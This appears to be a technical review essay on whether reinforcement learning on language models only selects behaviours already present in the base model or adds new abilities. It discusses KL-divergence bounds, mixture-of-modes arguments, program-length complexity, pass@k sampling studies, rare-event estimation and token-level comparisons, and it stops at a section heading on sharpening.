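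Li and Liu's unsupported regime has a different problem. They define it by p0(y | x) = 0, but a softmax gives almost no output a probability of exactly zero, so the regime is almost empty. The formula still holds for any probability above zero, however small. Making an output of probability e^-5000 nearly certain would take a reward of about 5,000β, which is large but finite. So the point at which the formula fails does not mark where elicitation ends and creation begins.

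Li and Liu also define "unsupported" more loosely, as unreachable with the current base model, budget and training process. Some behaviours fit this definition, but they seem to differ from the behaviours behind barriers only in having a smaller success probability.

The difference between tails and barriers holds up better, though the total probability doesn't show it. Suppose a solution takes 20 steps and the base model gets each one right one time in ten. The complete solution then has a probability of 10^-20, and a solution that needs one extremely improbable token could have the same probability. Sampling whole answers will not find either. But if a checker can confirm each step, each step can be retried until it is right, and the 20-step solution takes about 200 single-step attempts. A step checker does not help find the single improbable token. Calling something a barrier therefore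 implies a testable claim that checking intermediate steps would let a search succeed in few attempts.

### A limit on how far the distribution moves

A defender could instead say that fine-tuning changes the base model only slightly, by at most some number of nats of KL divergence on each prompt. This puts a ceiling on improvement. If the base model's success probability is c, any distribution q with success probability s > c must satisfy

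KL(q ‖ p0) ≥ s ln(s/c) + (1 − s) ln((1 − s)/(1 − c))

The right-hand side is the KL divergence between the two models when an observer sees only whether each output is correct. Discarding information can't increase a KL divergence (the data processing inequality), so the full divergence is at least as large.

*When Thoughts Become Memory* (2026) gives the exact size of the gap as s times the divergence between the two models' distributions over correct outputs, plus (1 − s) times the divergence between their distributions over incorrect outputs. Raising success with the least divergence from the base model therefore means leaving the relative odds among correct outputs, and among incorrect outputs, unchanged. Exponential reweighting with a 0/1 reward does this, and Wu and colleagues prove that every other distribution with the same success probability diverges more from the base model.

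| Base success probability | Nats needed to reach 50% | Nats needed to reach 90% | Highest success possible within 5 nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^-2 | 1.6 | 3.8 | 100% |
| 10^-6 | 6.2 | 12.1 | 41% |
| 10^-12 | 13.1 | 24.5 | 20% |
| 10^-30 | 33.8 | 61.8 | 8% |

When the base model's success probability c is tiny, raising it to s requires a divergence of about s ln(1/c) nats. For a target of 90%, each tenfold decrease in c adds about 2.1 nats. A tester doesn't need to know c exactly, because an upper limit on c gives a lower limit on the divergence. If the base model fails a question in all 8,192 attempts and the trained model succeeds 90% of the time, the distribution has moved by at least 6.8 nats, at 95% confidence. That would refute a claim that training never moves it by more than 5 nats.

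The last column of the table shows that a small divergence does not rule out new abilities. Within 5 nats, a success probability of 10^-30 can rise to 8%. This is possible because the divergence is an average over the trained model's own outputs, so a success that occurs 8% of the time contributes only 8% of its large log-ratio. Most people would say that a model has gained an ability if it goes from never solving a problem to solving it once in 13 attempts. A 5-nat limit does rule out reliable success when the starting probability is this low.

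Rao and colleagues use a version of the bound to argue against training on answers that a model finds only after many attempts. If a correct answer appears once in N tries, the minimum divergence needed to make it reliable grows with the logarithm of N. For a target of 90%, it is about 0.4 nats at N = 2 and 2.2 nats at N = 16. Their method draws two answers, and if both fail, it shows the model the correct answer and asks it to repair one of its attempts. But the bound depends only on the success probabilities before and after training, so a repaired answer can't lower the minimum for a given problem. It may still reduce the divergence that training adds beyond the minimum, since the repaired text stays close to what the model would have written.

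A limit on total divergence is also problematic for long answers. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) states the chain rule for KL divergence: the divergence between two models over whole texts is the sum of their expected divergences at each token. Spread over 5,000 tokens, 62 nats is 0.012 nats per token, about the divergence between a fair coin and one that lands heads 58% of the time. If success depends on many small choices, a model's success probability could in principle rise from 10^-30 to 90% while the model looks nearly unchanged at every token.

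Changes unrelated to ability can also increase the divergence. If the base model opens an answer with a certain phrase once in a million times and the trained model always does, that change alone adds 13.8 nats, more than is needed to raise a success probability from 10^-6 to 90%. A model could therefore exceed a 5-nat limit just by learning an opening phrase. A defender could count only the divergence computed over two bins, correct and incorrect, but that quantity depends only on c and s, so the limit would merely restate the rise in success on another scale.

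The idea of selection doesn't limit how far a fine-tuned model can diverge from its base model, since picking one text out of a million is as much a selection as picking one out of ten. Adding a limit makes the account testable, but the account then claims that fine-tuning makes only small changes, which could be false even if fine-tuning only selects.

### A fixed set of modes

The mode form of the account suggests a restriction with a clearer motive. Suppose the base model is a mixture of modes m_1, m_2 and so on, with weights w_i that add up to 1:

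p0(y | x) = Σ w_i m_i(y | x)

Suppose also that fine-tuning changes the weights from w_i to v_i but leaves the modes unchanged. If mode i solves a given problem with probability s_i, the fine-tuned model solves it with probability Σ v_i s_i. This is a weighted average of the modes' success probabilities, so it can't exceed the highest of them.

Under the selection account, the base model must also sometimes succeed through the best mode. Its success probability is at least the best mode's weight times that mode's success probability. A mode with a weight of 1/1,000 that solves a problem 60% of the time gives the base model a success probability of at least 0.0006. In 10,000 samples, the expected number of correct answers is then at least six, and the chance of seeing none is at most about 0.25%. If none appear and the fine-tuned model solves the problem 60% of the time, fine-tuning is very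 unlikely to have produced that rate by giving more weight to a mode that had a weight of 1/1,000 in the base model.

A defender can reply that the mode was rarer than 1/1,000, so the claim must specify a minimum weight. If n samples contain no success, they rule out, at 95% confidence, any mode whose weight times success probability exceeds about 3/n. Extremely rare modes are also implausible. If a success probability rises from 10^-30 to 90%, the mode responsible had a weight of at most about 10^-30. A model learns its modes from documents, and no collection of documents is large enough to include an author that rare. Such a mode would more likely be a by-product of the softmax than a character the model had learned to imitate.

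Shifting weight between modes can explain why training lowers success on some questions, which exponential reweighting with a 0/1 reward can't. Success on a question falls if training moves weight away from the only mode that solves it. This fits Wu and colleagues' finding that one trained model failed to solve 175 questions that its base model had solved.

To test the restriction, researchers need to identify the modes before training. One way is to give the base model a header that describes the author, as Amram did with owl lovers and train lovers. Researchers could write a hundred headers describing different kinds of experts, measure the base model's success rate under each, and predict that no fine-tuned model will beat the highest rate by more than sampling error. Marks and colleagues would not accept this prediction as a test of their account, because they allow post-training to teach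 the assistant things that no earlier persona knew.

Without such a list, the bound rules nothing out. If every output counts as a mode, the best mode for a problem is a correct answer, which always succeeds, so the bound on success is 100%.

A stronger objection is that an answer can combine modes, whereas in the mixture above one mode writes the whole answer. Suppose a problem alternates between algebra and geometry over 20 steps, and one mode can do only the algebra and another only the geometry. Neither mode can solve the problem alone, so the bound on the fine-tuned model's success rate is zero. But a model that learned to switch modes at every step would solve it every time. If the base model picked one of the two modes at random for each step, it would already succeed about once in a million attempts.

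If defenders of the selection account forbid switching between modes, any successful combination of two separate skills would refute their claim. If they permit it, they must treat each of the 2^20 (about a million) sequences of modes for this one problem as something the base model already had. Much of the disagreement about fine-tuning depends on this choice, because the base model had the parts of the solution but may not have had the ability to put them in the right order.

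### A short description

Reweighting in its general form allows a separate factor for every output, and a full list of those factors would be far too long to write out. One option is to call fine-tuning selection only if a short description can specify the change it makes.

The superficial alignment hypothesis, which dates from 2023, is an informal version of this idea. It holds that a model acquires almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that later training teaches it which style or format to use with people. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, object that nobody had defined "knowledge" or "capabilities" precisely, and they put program length in their place. The complexity of a task at performance level δ is the length of the shortest program that scores at least δ on it:

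C(T_δ) = min { length of P : score of P on T ≥ δ }

The conditional complexity C(T_δ | θ) is defined the same way, except that the program can also use a model's weights θ, which don't count towards its length. The hypothesis is then that many useful tasks require a long program without a pretrained model, but only a short one with access to it.

No algorithm can compute these lengths in general, so Vergara-Browne and colleagues looked for short programs and measured the ones they found. Some programs contained a compressed prompt, some contained compressed training examples and fine-tuned the model on them before using it, and some contained a small set of additional weights. The researchers did not count standard Python libraries towards the length. This let them compare several older arguments using the same measure. Earlier researchers had compressed the difference between a pretrained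 and a fine-tuned model to about one bit per parameter and taken this as a sign of how little fine-tuning adds. For SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters, that is 3 × 10^9 bits. The largest training set in the study was about a hundredth of that size, so the training examples describe the change far more briefly than the weights do.

Some of the programs were very short. Without adaptation, the three pretrained models in the study solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. A program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, raised the score of the largest model, Olmo3-32B, to 72.2%. For English-to-French translation, a program of 3,992 bits raised the smaller Olmo3-7B's score on BLEU, a standard measure of overlap with human translations, from 22.6 to 34.4.

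Vergara-Browne and colleagues also compared checkpoints from different stages of training. With randomly initialised weights, Olmo3-7B never scored above 1.1% on GSM8K, whatever program they tried. After pretraining it reached 67.6%, but this took a program of about 5 × 10^6 bits (625 kilobytes). On a test of instruction following, the best score rose from 26.6% to 68.5%, with a program of about three megabytes. After post-training, programs longer than 10^4 bits (about 1.3 kilobytes) barely improved the scores. Post-training had therefore greatly reduced the additional information needed to reach high scores, which were already possible after pretraining.

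These results fit a selection account, and they are stronger evidence for it than the reweighting identity because a random network could not have produced them, while the identity holds for random networks too. However, part of the effect of post-training may have a simpler cause, since the developers of both models had included the training data for GSM8K and for the instruction-following test in post-training.

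The hypothesis is easier to confirm than to refute. Finding a short program confirms that one exists, but a failed search doesn't rule one out, because a better search might succeed. Vergara-Browne and colleagues acknowledge that the program lengths they report are only upper limits. They also decline to say how short a program must be, or how high it must score, for adaptation to count as superficial.

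The claim becomes refutable if its defender fixes the methods and the program size in advance. A defender might predict that the study's methods will produce a program of at most a megabyte that brings a pretrained model up to the level of its post-trained version. This prediction is false for SmolLM3 on GSM8K. The pretrained model never got beyond 58.4%, and even that took 5 × 10^10 bits, while the post-trained version reached 82.8%. A program of 5 × 10^10 bits is about as large as a copy of the model's weights at 16 bits each. A size limit that large excludes nothing, since a program could contain the post-trained model. The search, rather than the pretrained model, may still be responsible for the failure, because post-training used far more data than the study's programs did.

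The definition also ignores running time, which matters a lot for problems with an automatic checker. A short program can list every possible proof in order of length, run a proof checker on each, and stop at the first that passes. Given unlimited time, it proves every provable theorem without any language model. Formal theorem proving is therefore a simple task under this definition, even before pretraining. A program that used a language model to suggest proofs would be just as short and much faster, but it could still take 10^30 samples. A short description captures selection in the interesting sense only if computation is also limited, which means setting a sampling budget again.

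### The algorithm and the network

A network trained to work as a calculator still assigns some probability to the word "duck" after "2 + 2 =". A contributor to *tsinghua paper does rl really incentivize reasoning capacity*, a LessWrong discussion of Yue and colleagues' paper, used this example to distinguish the network, which can output any text, from the algorithm it has learned, which would never output "duck". If someone forces the network to output "duck", it is no longer running the algorithm, and its internal activity is more like a random twitch.

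The commenter then imagined someone receiving a resolution of the P versus NP problem from the year 3000 and forcing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then a current model, to recite it. Each token would have a positive probability, but the activity inside the network would not correspond to any line of thought the learned algorithm could follow.

On this view, up to some number of samples, correct answers come from unlikely but coherent uses of the algorithm. Among a googol of samples, some correct answers come from a network behaving as if its weights were random. Pretraining builds the algorithm and reinforcement learning only adjusts it, so reinforcement learning can select only among the outputs the algorithm can reach, which are far fewer than all possible texts.

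This version rules out a lot even though every text has a positive probability, but it needs a way to tell the algorithm's outputs from those the network produces by accident. In the mixture that Hewitt and colleagues describe, the nearly uniform part gives any token a probability of at most about four in a million, which can serve as a rough floor. Tokens well above that floor get their probability from something the model learned. If reinforcement learning only selects among the algorithm's outputs, the trained model's correct answers should consist almost entirely of such tokens. If those answers regularly depend on tokens at or below the floor, the account is wrong.

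Another contributor to the discussion did something close to this for a single programming question. OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini wrote a short script, and the commenter used the base version of GPT-4 to compute the script's probability. The average log-probability was −0.90 per token, higher than the −1.87 for an answer that the base model had written itself, so by that measure the script was not improbable in the way "duck" was.

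An average log-probability can hide the token that matters. In a script of 1,000 tokens, one decisive token with a probability of 10^-9 lowers the average by only about 0.02 nats. A proper test would measure individual tokens and check which ones affect the solution, because a trained model may also use an unusual word or formatting mark that has no effect. Researchers could replace each improbable token with one that the base model prefers, let the trained model continue, and see whether it still reaches the right answer.

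The second commenter's main reply was that the sampling results are weaker evidence than the "duck" argument requires. A base model may overtake its trained version at large sample sizes merely because its answers are more varied, whether or not training added something to the algorithm. The commenter also described how training could move a model away from the original algorithm. Each update strengthens whatever computation led to a reward, and the next samples come from the updated network, so later updates can build on computations that were very unlikely at the start. Over a long run, the model may drift from what the original algorithm was likely to represent towards anything the network can output.

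Nobody doubts that more training could teach the calculator network to answer "duck", and that it would then be running a different algorithm. The disagreement is about how far reinforcement learning departs from the original algorithm in practice, which may depend on the length of the run. Researchers could save checkpoints at regular intervals and measure the probability of each one's correct answers under both the base model and the previous checkpoint. If training stays within the original algorithm, the base model should keep assigning reasonably high probability to the decisive tokens. If the reply is right, each checkpoint will assign reasonably high probability to the next one's answers, but the base model will assign them less and less. Every stage would then look like selection from the one before, even though the base model's algorithm could not have produced the final answers.

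## What sampling the base model shows

Anyone with access to a base model can estimate its success probability by sampling answers and counting the correct ones. An exact calculation would require checking every possible output. Several groups have made such estimates for models before and after outcome-reward RL. Given enough attempts, the base models they tested solve most of the questions that the trained models solve, and some that the trained models miss. How far this supports a selection account depends on the number of attempts and on what counts as a correct answer.

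### What a fixed number of samples can show

For one problem with success probability s, pass@k equals 1 − (1 − s)^k. Drawing exactly k answers gives a noisy estimate, so researchers usually draw a larger number n, count the correct ones, c, and work out how often a random choice of k answers from the n would include a correct one:

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. If 3 of 1,024 answers are correct, the estimate of pass@128 is 33%.

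A benchmark score averages the chance of solving a problem within k attempts over many problems, so the ranking of two models can change with k. Suppose a trained model solves half the problems 90% of the time and never solves the others, while its base model solves every problem 5% of the time. With one attempt per problem, the trained model scores 45% and the base model 5%. With 14 attempts, the base model is slightly ahead, and with 128 it solves nearly all the problems while the trained model stays at 50%.

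If n samples from the base model all fail, the 95% upper limit on the success probability s is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. It comes from solving (1 − s)^n = 0.05, since ln 20 is almost exactly 3. The limit is 0.023 after 128 failures, 0.012 after 256, 0.003 after 1,024 and 0.0004 after 8,192. The failures give no information about how far below the limit s is. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) notes that a count of zero can't distinguish a probability of 10^-10 from one of 10^-20.

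Chance also affects which questions look unsolved. A model with a 0.005 probability of solving a question on each attempt will fail all 256 attempts 28% of the time. After such a failure, a second batch of 256 from the same model would contain a success 72% of the time. If researchers drew the second batch from a trained model, they would probably record a newly solved question even if training had changed nothing.

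### Reaching below the sampling limit

Software can compute the exact probability that a base model will produce a given text, but the probability of one known correct solution is only a lower bound on the model's success probability, which is a sum over all correct outputs. The bound is usually far too low. Wu and colleagues used a small base model to score the much larger DeepSeek-R1's solutions to competition questions that both models had solved. The base model gave the tokens a geometric mean probability of about 0.81. At that rate, a 5,000-token solution has a probability of about 10^-467, although the base model had found its own correct answers within 8,192 attempts. Adding a million equally probable solutions to the sum would raise the bound only to 10^-461.

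Statisticians have better ways to estimate rare events. In importance sampling, which *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) describes for language models, we draw outputs from a different distribution q that produces the event often, and then correct for having done so:

s ≈ (1/n) Σ p0(y_i)/q(y_i), summed over the correct samples

If half of q's outputs are correct, and each correct one is 2 × 10^-9 times as probable under the base model as under q, then s is about 10^-9. But the correction is a product over all tokens, so a steady 1% difference per token grows to a factor of more than 10^21 over 5,000 tokens. If q rarely produces the kinds of solution that are most probable under the base model, most estimates are too low.

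In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) obtain q by adjusting a copy of the model's weights until the event becomes common. They tested the method on more than 300 events with probabilities as low as 10^-9, using models with about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters. Once they had trained q, they needed only 128 samples per estimate for events rarer than 10^-7 on the smaller model. The 95th-percentile error averaged 1.2 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 16. If they had instead drawn 128 samples directly from the model and the event had not occurred, they could have concluded only that its probability was probably below 0.023.

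An RL-trained model could serve as q, since it often produces correct answers. If training had reached the ideal optimum for a 0/1 reward, p0/q would be the same for every correct answer. Multiplying that ratio, computed from a single correct answer, by the trained model's success rate would then give the base model's exact success probability. Real training changes the odds of correct answers relative to one another, so the ratios would vary, perhaps enormously for long answers. Measuring this variation would also show how far training departed from the ideal reweighting.

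Another approach, splitting, expresses a tiny probability as a product of larger ones. If an output has to pass four stages, and one continuation in 100 passes each stage, the total probability is 10^-8. With 1,000 continuations per stage, about ten pass, and copies of those can start the next stage. Multiplying the four pass rates gives an estimate from 4,000 partial outputs, while plain sampling would need hundreds of millions of complete ones. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) uses such a product to estimate how often random inputs make a model produce a particular output.

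*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) applies a related method to long texts. The researchers pause generation at intervals, sort the unfinished texts into groups by how promising they look, copy the promising ones and discard some of the rest. Each text carries a weight, and the copying and discarding preserve each group's total weight. The estimate is the total weight of the texts in which the event occurred. Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is correct on average however they sort the texts, but bad sorting makes it very noisy, and a single run may still return zero.

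Both teams tested their methods on events such as toxic stories or the presence of particular tokens. Mathematical solutions are likely to be harder, because both methods need a sign of progress before the first complete success, and an unfinished solution often gives little sign of whether it will work.

### Base models that overtake their trained versions

Most of the evidence on RL so far comes from plain sampling. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue and colleagues compared models before and after RLVR in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. For mathematics they used Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and a Llama model with 8 billion. They drew 128 answers per question on most benchmarks and 1,024 on two sets of competition problems, AMC23 and AIME24. The versions of each model from before and after RLVR received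 the same prompt, without worked examples.

The trained models solved more problems with one attempt at each, but the base models usually overtook them within tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about nine percentage points ahead of its trained version at 128 attempts. On AIME24, one 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 questions, and its trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. In a block of about 50 programming problems, the model solved 23 before RL and 20 after it, including one it had not solved before.

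Yue and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter model themselves, on 2,000 problems from Omni-MATH, a collection of olympiad-level questions. They tested it on those problems, others from the same collection, and the easier benchmark MATH500.

| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New Omni-MATH problems, pass@1 | New Omni-MATH problems, pass@256 | MATH500, pass@256 |
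|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% | 96.2% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% | 97.2% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% | 96.0% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% | 95.4% |

The model lost coverage gradually, and after 150 steps it was still slightly ahead of its base model on MATH500. Models trained with five other algorithms were also slightly ahead, so the base model does not always have the advantage at large k. Most of the drop in coverage on new problems came after step 150, when pass@1 on those problems was rising only slowly.

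A KL penalty did not prevent the loss. With a coefficient of 0.001, pass@1 was about the same as without the penalty, but pass@128 was much lower. Lower randomness in the trained model's outputs explains only part of the loss. When Yue and colleagues raised a trained model's temperature until its outputs were as varied as the base model's, its pass@k improved slightly at large k but stayed below the base model's.

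Yue and colleagues also measured perplexity, the exponential of the average surprisal per token, on two AIME24 problems. Under the base model, the trained model's answers were about as predictable as the base model's own most predictable answers. They take this as evidence that the trained model's reasoning paths already existed in the base model's distribution. But an answer can be predictable on average even if a few decisive tokens are improbable, and two problems are too few to support a claim about all of a model's reasoning.

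Distillation gave a different result. A 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's solutions scored well above its base model at every k. Yue and colleagues base their exception for distillation on this result, but the two kinds of training also used different data.

Wu and colleagues controlled for this by training one base model on one dataset with both supervised fine-tuning and RL. On Minerva, the RL model led 40.8% to 36.0% with one attempt per question. With 256 attempts, it solved 12 questions that the base model had missed but failed 34 that the base model had solved, while the supervised model gained 28 and lost 18. Supervised fine-tuning matched or increased the base model's total coverage on all six benchmarks, while RL reduced it on four. The loss of coverage therefore depends on the training method.

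### Correct answers from faulty reasoning

Answers to AIME questions are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would get a given question right within 1,024 attempts 64% of the time, and within 8,192 attempts almost always. Wu and colleagues' 1.5-billion-parameter base model solved 93.3% of the AIME 2024 questions within 8,192 attempts, which is less than expected from random guessing. A high score with that many attempts is therefore weak evidence of reasoning unless someone also checks the solutions.

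Yue and colleagues read each model's solutions to the hardest questions it had solved, those with a success rate below 5%. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such questions, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME24, after removing questions that looked easy to guess, they found sound solutions for five of the base model's six clear cases and four of the trained model's six. Programming results agree, and a program is unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck. The base models can evidently reach at least some of their rare correct answers by reasoning, though these checks cover few questions.

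Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* that lucky answers explain the crossing curves. Their stricter score, CoT-Pass@K, counts an attempt only if both the final answer and the chain of thought (the written reasoning) are correct. People can't read hundreds of thousands of solutions, so an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model judged them. By this measure, a 32-billion-parameter model trained with DAPO scored higher than its base model at every K up to 1,024.

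The result depends on how accurately the judge assesses reasoning. If 1% of a base model's attempts reach the right answer by faulty reasoning, and the judge wrongly approves a tenth of those, the base model appears to solve the question within 1,024 attempts 64% of the time. This error tends to help the base model, so it can't explain the trained model's lead. A judge that rejects sound reasoning with skipped steps would hurt the base model if base models skip more steps than trained models do.

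Wen and colleagues also explain how a reward for final answers can improve reasoning. Suppose that 10% of a model's attempts reason correctly, and that correct reasoning gives the right answer 90% of the time and faulty reasoning 20% of the time. The average reward is then 0.27. Attempts with correct reasoning average 0.63 above this and the others 0.07 below it, so training favours correct reasoning even though the reward depends only on the final answer.

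This explanation is compatible with a selection account, because training strengthens sound reasoning that the model already produces in some attempts. If no attempt contained sound reasoning, training would reward only lucky guesses. Wen and colleagues' results therefore weaken the claim that RLVR shrinks what a model can do, but they don't show that it adds reasoning the base model could not have sampled.

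### Questions gained and lost

Wu and colleagues drew more answers per question than Yue and colleagues did, and compared the models on each question individually. They drew 4,096 or 8,192 on most of the mathematics benchmarks and 1,024 or 2,048 on most of the others, which covered science, programming, logic and factual recall.

| Trained model | Solved by both models | Gained by the trained model | Lost by the trained model |
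|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B-v1 | 2,400 | 36 | 163 |
| ProRL-1.5B-v2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus (14B) | 2,474 | 16 | 23 |

Every model lost more questions than it gained, but the difference was small for the last one and could be due to chance. Only nine of the 48 questions that ProRL-1.5B-v2 gained were in mathematics. It and its base model both failed on another 793 questions.

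In a separate run, Wu and colleagues followed training over 300 steps, with 256 attempts per question. On OlympiadBench, another set of competition problems, the model had gained 13 questions and lost 22 by step 30. By step 300 it had lost 61, and only 5 gains remained, so some questions that became solvable early in training did not stay solvable.

The largest budgets, up to 16,384 attempts, were for puzzles from Reasoning Gym, a collection of automatically generated tasks not included in the table. In graph colouring, a model must colour the points of a network so that no two connected points share a colour. On a hard version of this task, ProRL solved 96% of the puzzles with one attempt and its base model solved 12%, but both solved all of them within 2,048 attempts. RL made correct answers far more reliable on puzzles the base model could already solve occasionally, as a selection account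 predicts.

On three other tasks, ProRL stayed ahead of the base model up to the largest number of attempts tested. In graph colouring with 20 points, ProRL solved 88% of the puzzles with one attempt and all of them with eight, while the base model solved only 90% with 4,096. In arc_1d, which asks for transformations of rows of digits, ProRL led 68% to 57% with 2,048 attempts. In boxnet, a planning task, it led 49% to 35% with 16,384.

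A lasting lead looks like evidence against selection, but the boxnet results have a simpler explanation. ProRL's scores closely match those of the base model with 32 times as many attempts:

| ProRL attempts | ProRL score | Base model attempts | Base model score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 21.0% | 256 | 20.9% |
| 64 | 28.3% | 2,048 | 28.9% |
| 512 | 34.3% | 16,384 | 34.5% |

When s is small, making 32 times as many attempts has almost the same effect on pass@k as multiplying s by 32. The ideal reweighting with a 0/1 reward would produce that increase in s at β = 0.29. ProRL's lead on boxnet is therefore about what we would expect if training had multiplied the odds of success on every puzzle by 32, though we can't tell from averages whether it did so on each one.

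The same explanation fails for leg_counting, where a model adds up the legs of a list of animals. ProRL solved 28% of the puzzles with one attempt, 30% with two, and no more with 1,024. The base model rose from 4% with one attempt to 40% with 1,024. The ideal reweighting can't make any puzzle harder, so training must also have moved probability away from correct answers on some of them. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) offers a possible mechanism, in which a model can answer in a correct or an incorrect mode and training on few samples commits it to the incorrect one.

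Wu and colleagues suggest two reasons why some tasks show gains. RL may teach a model to combine operations that it could already perform separately but rarely combined correctly. It may also teach the answer format that the checker requires. The base model often wrote fractions or lists in a form that the checker rejected, so the researchers had to extend the checker to accept them. Otherwise, they could have mistaken a change in format for a new ability.

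Results also differ on other kinds of tasks. In *Beyond Reasoning* (2026), on factual recall, RL-trained models have a large lead up to 64 attempts, and the gap narrows towards 256. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) finds the reverse on one category of tool-use tasks. The base agent did slightly better with one attempt (36.3% to 33.5%), but the RL-trained agent led by four points at 64. The paper concludes that the base agent couldn't solve the additional problems the RL-trained agent solved, with any number of attempts. But 64 failures are compatible with a success probability of over 4% per attempt, so the experiment can't support that conclusion.

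### Why pass@256 can fall while a model learns

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, argue that a model may have learned something new even if its pass@k falls at large k. RLVR often samples eight answers per problem. If one of the eight is correct, the estimated success probability is 1/8, and at that rate pass@256 is already within about 10^-15 of 1. Further training on the problem can raise pass@1 but can't noticeably raise pass@256. It can also narrow the model's range of answers, which may make other problems harder to solve.

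Their 7-billion-parameter model showed this pattern on two difficult benchmarks. Between the 5th and the 20th pass through the training data, average pass@1 rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. During the same run, some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable, but more problems stopped being solvable, so a single average does not show the gains.

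Chen and colleagues then updated the model only on problems where all eight sampled answers were wrong. This raised pass@256 above the base model's level on difficult benchmarks. These updates could only make the sampled mistakes less likely, which left more probability for all other answers, including correct ones. So RL can help a model solve more problems within 256 attempts, and the usual decline results partly from which problems developers train on.

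This is evidence against the claim that RLVR never makes new problems solvable within a stated sampling budget. It is much weaker evidence that training created abilities from nothing, because a base model that failed a problem 256 times could easily have had a 0.5% chance of solving it on each attempt. Settling the question would take many thousands of base-model samples on each newly solved problem.

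### The sizes of the models tested

Yue and colleagues tested models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Wen and colleagues tested a model at the upper end of that range, and note that the cost of RLVR has kept most studies to 32 billion parameters or fewer. Wu and colleagues' counts cover models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. These experiments do not directly test the largest models of 2026, and RL could add either less or more to larger models. A larger base model may already solve more problems occasionally, which would leave RL less to add. But it also gives a training run more successes to reward on hard problems, and a longer run has more opportunity to move the model away from its base.

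### Small changes at many tokens

Pass@k measures only whether an answer succeeds. *Sparse but Critical*, a paper from Alibaba's Qwen team, examines what RL changes within an answer. It compares the next-token probabilities of 32-billion-parameter models before and after RL, at every position in texts written by the trained model. The predictions were nearly identical at more than 83% of positions for a model trained with DAPO, and at more than 98% for SimpleRL, which had more restrictive training.

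Where the base and trained models' predictions differed substantially, RL had mostly re-ranked tokens that were already plausible under the base model. The trained model's most probable token was among the base model's top three in more than 80% of cases for DAPO and 90% for SimpleRL. Only about 5% of DAPO's top tokens at these positions had a base probability below 0.01, and almost none of SimpleRL's did.

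These few changes account for most of the improvement. The researchers had the base model answer AIME 2024 questions but took the next token from the trained model wherever the two disagreed strongly. Replacing about 38 tokens per answer raised accuracy from 8% to SimpleRL's level of 25%. To match DAPO's 44%, they had to replace about 280 tokens, or 8% of the text. In the opposite experiment, putting 29 of the base model's tokens into SimpleRL's answers lowered accuracy to about 8% again.

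Promotions of improbable tokens are rare but may have a disproportionate effect. *On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning* (2026) shows that, other things being equal, the size of a token's update is proportional to 1 − p, where p is its current probability. A token with a probability of 0.01 therefore gets an update 99 times as large as one with a probability of 0.99. When the researchers used top-p sampling at 0.95 to exclude improbable tokens from the training samples, the trained model performed substantially worse.

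Standard tests of base models exclude many of these tokens too. Yue et al. and Wu et al. both sampled at temperature 0.6 with top-p 0.95. If a base model gives one token a probability of 0.9 and another 0.01, the lower temperature reduces the second to about 0.0005. Top-p sampling then removes that token, so drawing more samples can't produce an answer that needs it.

Comparing next-token predictions also helps the base model, because at each position it continues text that the trained model has written. A token may be an obvious choice after 500 well-chosen tokens, even if the base model would almost never have written those 500 tokens itself.

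Small differences in token probability also multiply across a text. Suppose the base model gives the trained model's choice a probability of 0.3 at each of 280 positions, and the trained model gives it 0.9. Each choice is plausible under both models, yet the complete text is more than 10^133 times less probable under the base model. The gap in accuracy is far smaller, since the base model still answers 8% of the questions correctly. Many of the replaced tokens differ only in wording, and the base model can reach a correct answer in other ways.

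The outcome is very different if a problem has only one workable approach, with 20 decisions that all have to be right. If the base model makes each one correctly with probability 0.3, it solves the problem about three or four times in 100 billion attempts. If RL raises each probability to 0.9, the trained model succeeds 12% of the time. A token-level study would show that RL had only re-ranked plausible options, but 16,384 samples from the base model would almost certainly include no correct solution.

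## Sharpening theory: gains that need no outside information

In the reinforcement learning experiments above, a checker marked each answer as right or wrong. But language models can also improve by training on their own unmarked outputs. This is puzzling, because a model's own text can't contain information about mathematics that the model lacked.

In *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) argue that such gains are computational. A model can score a given answer with little computation, but finding its highest-scoring answer may take an enormous search. Similarly, 8,633 determines its prime factors, 89 and 97, but finding them takes more work than multiplying them. Training can make the highest-scoring answer easy to produce without adding any information. They call this sharpening, and it is the strictest form of the selection account, since the base model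 supplies both the outputs and the standard for choosing among them.

### Why the most probable answer is hard to find

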